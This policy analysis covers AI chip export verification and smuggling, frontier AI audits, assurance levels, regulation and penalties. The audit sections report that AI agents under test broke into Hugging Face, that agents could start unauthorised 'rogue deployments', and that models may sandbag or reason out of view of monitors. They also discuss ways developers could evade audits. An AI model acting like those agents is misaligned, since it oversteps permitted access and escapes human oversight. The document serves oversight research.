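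Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, values the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion. Grunewald's cost estimates imply a price of about $50,000 per chip, so that would buy roughly 50,000 chips. If the allegations are true and most of the servers reached China, one network moved about half the estimated total number of chips smuggled in 2024. The two figures may cover different periods, but the comparison makes an annual total in the tens or hundreds of thousands more plausible.

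The indictment also alleges that the defendants used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had already gone to China, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

### Documents and customer checks

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) compares ten ways of checking on exported chips and their users, all of which BIS could introduce within about a year. It rates a method high if even a well-resourced buyer with links to a state would find it hard to evade, medium if a sophisticated buyer could evade it, and low if a moderately resourced company could defeat it on its own. The ratings are the researchers' judgement and do not come from tests. The table gives their view of the main methods, with the two kinds of video inspection combined.

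| Method | Evidence | Who does the checking | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Paper trail for a sample of chips | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low |
| Customer checks | Who owns and runs the buyer | Exporter or auditor | Medium |
| Site visits | Chips and serial numbers in the data centre | BIS or auditor | High |
| Video inspection | Live pictures of the data centre | BIS or auditor | Medium |
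| Random recall | The chip itself | BIS or auditor, through US embassies | High |
| Signal delay | Greatest possible distance from a known server | Chipmaker, with exporter or user | High |

The "auditor" in the table would be a private company with BIS accreditation. BIS has no system for accrediting such companies yet.

A document check follows a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data centre. The checker compares the licence, invoice and shipping declaration with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's record of what arrived. Any mismatch in quantities, names or destinations is a reason to investigate. However, people can forge documents, and chips often change hands several times. Nvidia sells some chips directly, but many go through server makers, distributors and a large number of small resellers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee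 in December 2026 that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer". Avellar and Grunewald think document checks are mainly useful for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited buyers.

Before the sale, the exporter checks the customer by collecting its registration, owners, directors, data-centre addresses and intended use, then screening the names against the Entity List and other government lists. Commercial software can search company records for hidden links to restricted organisations, but it can only find what is in its database. The exporter can also compare the order with the buyer's normal business and question, for example, a small biology laboratory that wants thousands of AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate this comparison low because a determined buyer can set up or buy a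 company whose business would justify the order.

These checks make it harder for a restricted buyer to hide behind another company. They don't show what happens after delivery, so an honest buyer that later resells its chips would pass.

### Site visits and video

An inspector at a data centre compares the serial numbers on the chips with a list of what should be there. Checking a random sample is usually enough. If 1% of the chips on the list are missing and the inspector looks for 300 of them, the probability of finding at least one gap is

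1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. The length of the list makes little difference, so 300 checks work almost as well for 100,000 chips as for 10,000. The share that is missing makes a large difference. If only 0.1% of the chips are gone, the same 300 checks find a gap about 26% of the time. Replicas also reduce the chance of detection. If 1% of the chips are missing but convincing replicas have taken the place of half of those, it falls to about 78%.

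The calculation assumes that the inspector has a correct list and samples from every place the chips are supposed to be, and both are hard to arrange. BIS's records show how many chips a buyer has received, but its general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep a log of what they have now. Only data centres in BIS's "validated end user" programme, which approves trusted buyers in advance, have to keep inventory logs and report on them twice a year. A smuggler is also likely to divert a whole shipment instead of 1% of the chips at each site. In that case, checking 300 chips at one honest data centre would not reveal that another is empty.

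Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits highly, which seems generous given the Super Micro indictment. By their account, the replicas carried manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. They recommend that inspectors confirm in advance who will meet them, look for signs of tampering and make sure the equipment works. A stronger test is to have a running chip prove its identity with the secret cryptographic key that the manufacturer built into it. This would catch a non-working replica at once, but the visit would take longer and cost more.

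Inspecting by video costs less than visiting. BIS or an auditor can watch through fixed cameras, much as nuclear inspectors do, or tell an employee with a camera where to walk and which server to open. The main danger is fake footage, since AI can now generate convincing video in real time. Inspectors can respond by making unpredictable requests, such as asking the employee to hold up a code the inspectors have just supplied, and by using cameras that sign their footage cryptographically. Avellar and Grunewald still consider video easier to stage than a visit. They would use it mostly for routine checks and send officers to the riskiest sites or those where something looks wrong.

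### Recalling chips at random

Under a recall system, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and order the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine each chip and return it. An owner that failed to send the chip, or sent one that showed signs of tampering, would face an investigation.

An inspector has to make 100 site visits to check 300 chips at 100 data centres, but BIS can recall 300 chips from anywhere by sending 300 letters. If 1% of all registered chips had gone missing, BIS would have the same 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing, even if all the missing chips came from a single site.

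The burden on owners would be fairly small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at a US supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults, so data centres already know how to swap chips. BIS could lend a replacement while it had the original.

The proposal's high rating depends on a central register of who owns each chip, which does not exist. Foreign resellers would have to keep it up to date, and some of their governments may not want to help. The deadline is also weaker evidence of a chip's location than it first appears, because a flight from southern China to Singapore takes only a few hours. BIS could therefore require owners to use an established courier, whose records would show where the parcel started. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a counterfeit, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting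 in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### Measuring distance by signal delay

A chip that is running and connected to a network can help to prove its own location. A server at a known place sends it a message, the chip replies using its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply took. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel in each direction:

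maximum distance = 200 km per ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is probably much closer than that, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A slow reply is much less informative, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far from one.

This works better in countries farther from China. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, China's southernmost large island, so a chip that answers a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. A server there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China, which leaves almost no time for ordinary network delays. Countries close to China would need many more servers, placed near the data centres.

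Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that the chip software would cost less than $1 million and the servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. These costs are very small for an industry that sells single chips for tens of thousands of dollars.

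One way to evade the check is to use a faster kind of network connection, which can make a chip seem closer than it is. No signal travels faster than light in a vacuum, however, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Anyone who gained control of the reference servers could falsify the results altogether. A more basic limitation is that a chip in a box or a warehouse cannot reply. Smuggled chips may never reply either, so the method needs a rule requiring owners to connect their chips by a certain date, and someone to investigate any that do not reply.

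None of these methods shows who is using a chip. Since the November 2026 rule, BIS also needs to know how much computing power each data centre rents to Chinese companies, and the chips they use may be where the licence requires them to be. An auditor could examine the operator's allocation logs, bills and usage records, a method that Avellar and Grunewald rate as medium. The auditor would have to count the chips assigned to each customer and find out who owns the customer. Operators would also have to share information to spot a customer that splits its work among them.

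### Private export auditors

Most of these checks need more staff than BIS has. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would be enough. Grunewald proposes requiring importers of certain goods, including AI chips, to hire a private, BIS-accredited auditor. The auditor would inspect data centres at random and report suspected violations to BIS. BIS could make hiring an auditor a condition of the licence, or exempt buyers who hired one from needing a licence. Accounting firms, inspection companies and new specialist businesses could compete for the work.

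Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% probability of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. This would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price. BIS would need six to fourteen staff to supervise the programme.

The estimate of $2.5 million a year may be too low. At 70 inspections a month, it allows slightly less than $3,000 for each, which is not much for a visit by trained people who may have to fly to another country. Even at five times that cost, the programme would add only 0.025% to the price of the chips.

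The detection rate is more doubtful, because it depends on how many sites there are. Suppose a million chips are spread evenly over 140 data centres, about 7,000 in each, and auditors choose a site at random for every inspection. After 420 inspections in six months, the chance that they have visited any particular site is about 95%. If the same chips are spread over 2,000 sites with 500 in each, the chance falls to about 19%. Grunewald's estimate assumes that auditors visit larger sites more often, which is sensible when every chip is equally likely to go missing. But smugglers can use small sites that auditors seldom visit, so auditors would have to consider other warning signs as well as size, such as a new company with no obvious customers. The estimate also assumes that each visit would expose the diversion, which replicas might prevent.

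Auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the importers they inspect choose and pay them. An auditor that finds violations may lose clients to one that finds fewer. BIS would approve each audit plan and could penalise an auditor that failed to carry it out, but an auditor can complete every inspection in its plan without looking carefully. BIS would have to repeat some inspections itself to detect this, and its record with its own verifications is not encouraging. It could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors to importers and collecting the fees centrally.

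Even reliable detection would do little to deter a shell company set up for a single order, and the chips may have been in China for months by the time an auditor finds them missing. The discovery would still help BIS stop the next shipment and might lead it to a seller that ignored warning signs.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location checking. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require security mechanisms for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In July, lawmakers moved to add it and two other chip export bills to the annual defence bill, and China condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

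As of 9 December 2026, the act was not yet law. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that negotiators had released the final text of the defence bill on 8 December, with chip-tracking requirements in it, and that the House could vote that week. The Business Times (2026), in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, expected Congress to pass it within days. The controversy over Nvidia and Megaspeed had helped build support. A year earlier, Nvidia and the White House had kept a different chip-export measure out of the defence bill.

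In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Still, Nvidia's own work on location software makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

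The act might not lead to signal-delay checks. The version the committee passed in March let the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including site inspections and signals from the chip. Newsroom America also lists statements by the companies among the options, which would be much weaker evidence. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random or at short notice. An owner that knows when the inspectors are coming can prepare. The Commerce Department could fix this in the detailed rules, since the wording does not prevent surprise visits.

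The March version gave the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the final bill keeps that deadline and becomes law in December 2026, exporters may not have to comply until December 2027. The requirement would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country after it takes effect, so it would miss chips already abroad unless they moved again.

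## Compliance audits of AI developers

A regulator could know where all the advanced chips are and still not know what developers have trained on them or whether the resulting models are safe. To find out, somebody has to examine the developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system for auditing the companies that build the most capable closed-weight models. They acknowledge that nobody has yet carried out the full version. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in more audits.

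### The stages of an audit

An audit needs a standard, which may be a law, an industry norm or the company's own published safety policy. The auditor checks the company's factual claims, for example that it ran certain tests before releasing a model. The auditor also evaluates whether the company's safeguards meet the standard.

Brundage and colleagues would have audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of weights or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one product can be misleading. A developer may have research models and internal tools with far wider permissions than the product the auditor tested. It may also loosen a filter a week after the test. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without any of the public product's filters.

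The developer often sets the scope of an audit. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own response to the incident. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) later wrote to OpenAI that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June, so at least some of the activity probably fell outside METR's dates. METR's findings could therefore be correct for the period it examined and still miss much of what had happened.

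An auditor's access to a model may be limited to sending it questions as a customer would, or may extend to reading its written reasoning, inspecting its weights, or testing a version without safeguards to see what a user could do if the safeguards failed. The auditor also needs incident reports and records of who approved a release and how the company used its chips. Interviews help establish whether staff follow the written procedures. For incident investigations, METR also wants to search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

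Companies reasonably worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises or on laptops the company monitors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system with six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

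During testing, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, runs new ones and tries to get around the safeguards. It should also confirm that the model under test is the one customers use, and look for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. The volume of evidence can be a problem. At OpenAI, three investigators spent six days on site and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

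The company then sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors. It can also fix problems before publication, which is good for safety but may make the published report more favorable than the auditor's first findings. If the company has refused access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against it, much as a financial auditor qualifies its opinion or declines to give one when a client withholds records. The board, and sometimes a regulator, receives the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The report should state the assumptions behind its conclusions, since a new release can make them out of date within days.

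The consequences of an adverse finding depend on the law. A regulator with the necessary powers may order the company to fix the problem, restrict the model or seek a fine, while a private evaluator can only publish its findings. In its original review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from AI that automates research, but Anthropic had no legal duty to act on this finding.

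### Procedure and safety

An auditor can establish that a developer ran every test in its policy and that the right executive approved the release. The model may still be dangerous, because the tests may be poor or the policy may tolerate too much risk. A developer can also skip a required review and release a harmless model. Brundage and colleagues give examples of audit conclusions about procedure ("confirmed the release gate was followed") and about danger ("no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks"). The second kind is more useful but less certain, since a more skilled tester might have found such evidence.

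Regulators tend to find procedure easier to enforce because they can clearly establish a breach when a document is missing, but not when they disagree with a developer about risk. However, a developer whose procedures are undemanding can easily pass an audit of them. Many leading developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and control catastrophic risks, and these are the obvious standard to audit against.

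Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% if it covered the subject with few details, and 100% for an exemplary commitment. "We may consider" earned less than "we will". One or other of two researchers gave each initial score, and two more checked the results for consistency. The criteria had different weights within four areas (identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance), and the four areas counted equally. Anthropic's overall score, for example, was

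(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34%

This was the highest of the twelve scores. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic benchmark does not fully explain the low scores. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and none scored more than 10% on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had identified before.

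These scores rate documents, so a careless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful one with a short policy. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of criteria. Meta scored 21% here, slightly above Google DeepMind's 20%, but another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the policy the researchers scored.

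Still, the study identifies a real difficulty for auditors. An auditor can check whether a company kept a promise to stop development when a model passes a certain test score. But if the company promised to consider stopping "as appropriate", an auditor could report almost nothing it did as a breach.

### The four assurance levels

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much others can rely on an audit's result.

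| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, obvious gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | Negligence, selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs, sophisticated fraud |
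| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data, any system or decision, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware up, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated |

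At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word for things it can't test. At AAL-2, it relies mainly on evidence it gathered itself but assumes the company is not actively deceiving it. An AAL-3 conclusion is very likely to be true, but a rival who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity would not accept it when the stakes were very high. AAL-4 is for those cases, such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

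Under the compliance condition, the gap between AAL-2 and AAL-3 matters because an audit at AAL-1 or AAL-2 raises p for a careless developer but raises it much less for one that sets out to deceive the auditor. AAL-1 and AAL-2 are the only levels anyone can currently reach. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

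Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to audits. Very rough estimates put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. An AAL-2 audit at the low end costs as much as 20 advanced chips at about $50,000 each. Companies probably worry more about delayed releases and the exposure of their methods.

Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access to models as any member of the public. Only a few developers took part in deeper assessments, usually under confidential contracts. The evaluators tested a model once and rarely looked at how the company made decisions. The best work, including an early METR review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, reached AAL-1.

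Access has improved somewhat since then. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal model, read the model's raw reasoning and see private information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

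New models may be harder to audit. Blumenthal pointed out that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones. An auditor who reads a model's written reasoning learns less if the model does more of its reasoning without writing it down.

### Legal powers over developers

The EU has the strongest powers. A developer that knows it is building one of the most advanced models must tell the European Commission, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to penalise a developer just for refusing a request for documents, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the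 model or appoint independent experts to do so.

A further regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it covers the technical means of access, the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information, among other subjects. In proceedings that may end in a fine, the developer can respond in writing to the preliminary findings and has rights of access to the file. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the outcome may be an order to reduce a risk as well as a fine.

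These powers allow the Commission to inspect a developer when it sees a reason to, but the AI Act does not make every developer hire an auditor each year. The Commission must therefore choose where to direct its evaluation unit, which started with 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that included a delay to the Act's rules for high-risk applications. Lawfare notes that this delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

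California's SB 53, the main US state law on frontier models, relies on publication and reporting. A large developer must publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the National Law Review. It must also send the state a summary every three months of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, according to a second National Law Review article. The law does not require an independent audit, so the state depends heavily on what developers and their employees choose to tell it.

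Under the California Business and Professions Code, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Making voluntary promises binding is a real advance, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that writes its own standard can make compliance easier by making the standard vaguer, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

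New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and also does not require outside audits. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. As amended, it is due to take effect in January 2027. Brundage and colleagues judged that both state laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms such as emotional dependence.

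The federal government has mostly tried to restrain such laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Blumenthal, however, has proposed an Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act that would require independent audits.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, namely the EU and nineteen others that have no frontier developer of their own. Only the EU has a binding rule that makes model developers undergo evaluation. Several of the other nineteen have set up bodies to test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on what they find.

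### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors of AI developers can face the same conflict of interest as private export auditors if the companies they examine choose and pay them. Financial auditing has had this problem for decades. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. At AAL-3, they say, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

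The best evidence on this comes from a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). The plants had to have their pollution audited each year, and normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For about half of the plants, selected at random, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent teams repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

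Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Plants audited under the new system also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

This is strong evidence that the way auditors get work and pay affects what they report. It is less clear which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. The repeated measurements would be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare both readings with a legal limit, but no equivalent measurement shows whether a model is safe. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of plants and many auditors than with a handful of developers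 and very few qualified evaluators. The plants in Gujarat also knew that a regulator with the power to punish them would read the audit reports.

METR's experience suggests that changing who pays for audits would not be enough. METR relies on donations and took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, but it still needs companies to let it in. In its four-company pilot, METR let any participant withdraw without public notice until that participant had approved the use of its private information. It also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. During the OpenAI investigation, METR was aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. METR stands by its conclusions in both cases,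 and few auditors are so open about the pressures on them. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure, because a company could not shut out an auditor that criticized it.

### The dispute over OpenAI's contact with METR

Auditors also depend on employees willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

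Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang says the company's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about GPT-6 Astra to the press and said they feared OpenAI might use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access.

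OpenAI disputes this. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

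Developers are entitled to punish real breaches of confidentiality, and would be less willing to admit auditors if they could not. But whatever the reason for these dismissals, employees who saw METR's main contact escorted out of the building may say less to the next investigator. An audit agreement could reduce this problem by specifying in advance what staff may discuss and having an outside body settle disputes about it.

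Existing law gives limited protection to employees who report dangers at AI developers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* protects employees who deal with critical safety incidents when they disclose serious dangers or violations to certain recipients, including the Attorney General, federal authorities and people in the company with authority over them. Private evaluators such as METR are not among these recipients.

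### Jurisdiction, access and a complete list

An auditor can do little about a developer that no regulator can reach. A developer that stays out of the EU market, for example, can ignore the European Commission's requests for documents. Voluntary commitments do not solve this problem. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's leading developers, had published no safety framework at the time of Stelling and colleagues' study, so an auditor would have had no company policy to check them against.

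Jurisdiction is of little use to a regulator that cannot compel access. Such a regulator would depend on developers' cooperation, as METR did. The companies in METR's pilot could have withdrawn, and OpenAI chose the dates for the Hugging Face investigation.

The auditor also needs a complete list of the company's models, training runs and chips. As with chips, random sampling cannot find anything that is missing from the list. One way to look for omissions is to compare the computing power a company owns with the work in its records. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their maximum speed on 16-bit numbers. In 30 days they perform about

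100,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations

If the records account for 95% of this, the remaining 5% comes to about 5 × 10²⁴ operations a month, enough to train a hidden model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk in two months. The comparison also fails if the developer has chips that the auditor doesn't know about. Export records and sellers' accounts can help reveal chips that come from abroad. If the developer gets its chips at home, from a supplier outside the regulator's reach, the auditor has only the list that the developer decides to provide.

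## Fines and exclusion from markets for companies

An audit can establish that a company broke a rule, but the company loses nothing until someone imposes a penalty. Most AI laws rely on fines (F in the compliance condition). Governments can also restrict what a company buys or sells, which determines A. The largest penalties so far have come under US export law, which is older than the AI laws and has a longer record of cases.

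### How governments impose each penalty

BIS can impose a civil fine without going to court or proving that the company meant to break the law. It sends the company a letter setting out the charges, and most companies then negotiate a settlement. The Department of Justice brings criminal cases, which require evidence of wilful or knowing misconduct. Civil and criminal investigations often run in parallel, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, and a company may have to hand over documents quickly, make staff available for interviews and let investigators copy the data on its computers. A convicted company pays a fine and may spend time on probation, with yearly compliance reports and audits, while individuals may go to prison if convicted.

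A denial order bars a company from taking part in exports that fall under US rules, and bars everyone else from supplying it with the goods those rules cover. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued 29 after criminal convictions in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The best-known case is ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had illegally sent US goods to Iran. In 2017 ZTE agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion, but it then broke the terms of the settlement, and BIS issued a denial order in April 2018. Without US components, ZTE stopped its main operations within about a month. BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion and replace its board.

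US agencies can put a foreign company on the Entity List without a conviction if they believe its activities threaten national security. Its suppliers then need licences, so how much the company loses depends on how many BIS grants. By BIS's count, the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for listed companies, or roughly 525 a year, mostly for Huawei and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading chip foundry. Between April and December 2025, BIS granted 16. The bureau presents this drop as an achievement of the Trump administration, and licences vary greatly in value, but a listing probably cost a company far more in 2025 than a few years earlier.

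Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The developer then loses European customers in addition to any fine, but a recall cannot retrieve copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. California's SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty.

### The maximum fines

| Law | Violation | Maximum | Who acts |
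|---|---|---|---|
| US export law, civil | Any violation | About $374,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater | BIS |
| US export law, criminal | Wilful violation | $1 million per violation, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals | Department of Justice, through the courts |
| EU AI Act | Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | National authorities |
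| EU AI Act | Breach of the rules for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| SB 53 (California) | Failure to publish, report or follow the developer's own framework, or a false statement | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General, through the courts |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Failure to report, or a false statement | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State Attorney General, through the courts |

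The $374,000 figure is for 2025, and the government adjusts it for inflation. For small companies, the AI Act caps fines for prohibited practices at the lower of the two figures. New York's legislature originally passed maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, and later amendments cut both by 90%.

No fine under the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act was publicly known by early December 2026. That is weak evidence of how strict regulators will be. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August, and the RAISE Act is not yet in force. European proceedings are also slow enough that a case the Commission opened as soon as it could impose fines might still be undecided.

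### What exporters have paid

In February 2026 Applied Materials, a Californian company that makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million, the second-largest penalty in BIS's history. It had shipped ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties, to SMIC in China without a licence. The company did part of the assembly in the United States and finished the machines in South Korea before shipping them. BIS (2026) valued the shipments at about $126 million, so the fine was twice their value, the most the law allows.

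Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) reports 56 illegal shipments. At the limit of $374,000 per violation, the maximum penalty would have been about $21 million. For expensive equipment, the limit based on the value of the goods therefore allows a much larger fine.

Cadence, the design-software company whose customer was an alias for a Chinese military university, agreed in July 2025 to pay BIS $95 million. It also forfeited $45 million in the criminal case.

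BIS reports about $324 million in penalties for 2025, up from about $16 million for 2024. The 2025 total consists of $108 million in civil penalties and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. Cadence accounts for $95 million of the civil penalties. The rest came to about $13 million, not much more than the civil total of $10 million the year before. BIS completed 53 civil cases in fiscal year 2025, and the 52 besides Cadence averaged about $250,000 each. Applied Materials has also received a large fine, but most exporters that BIS penalises still pay modest sums.

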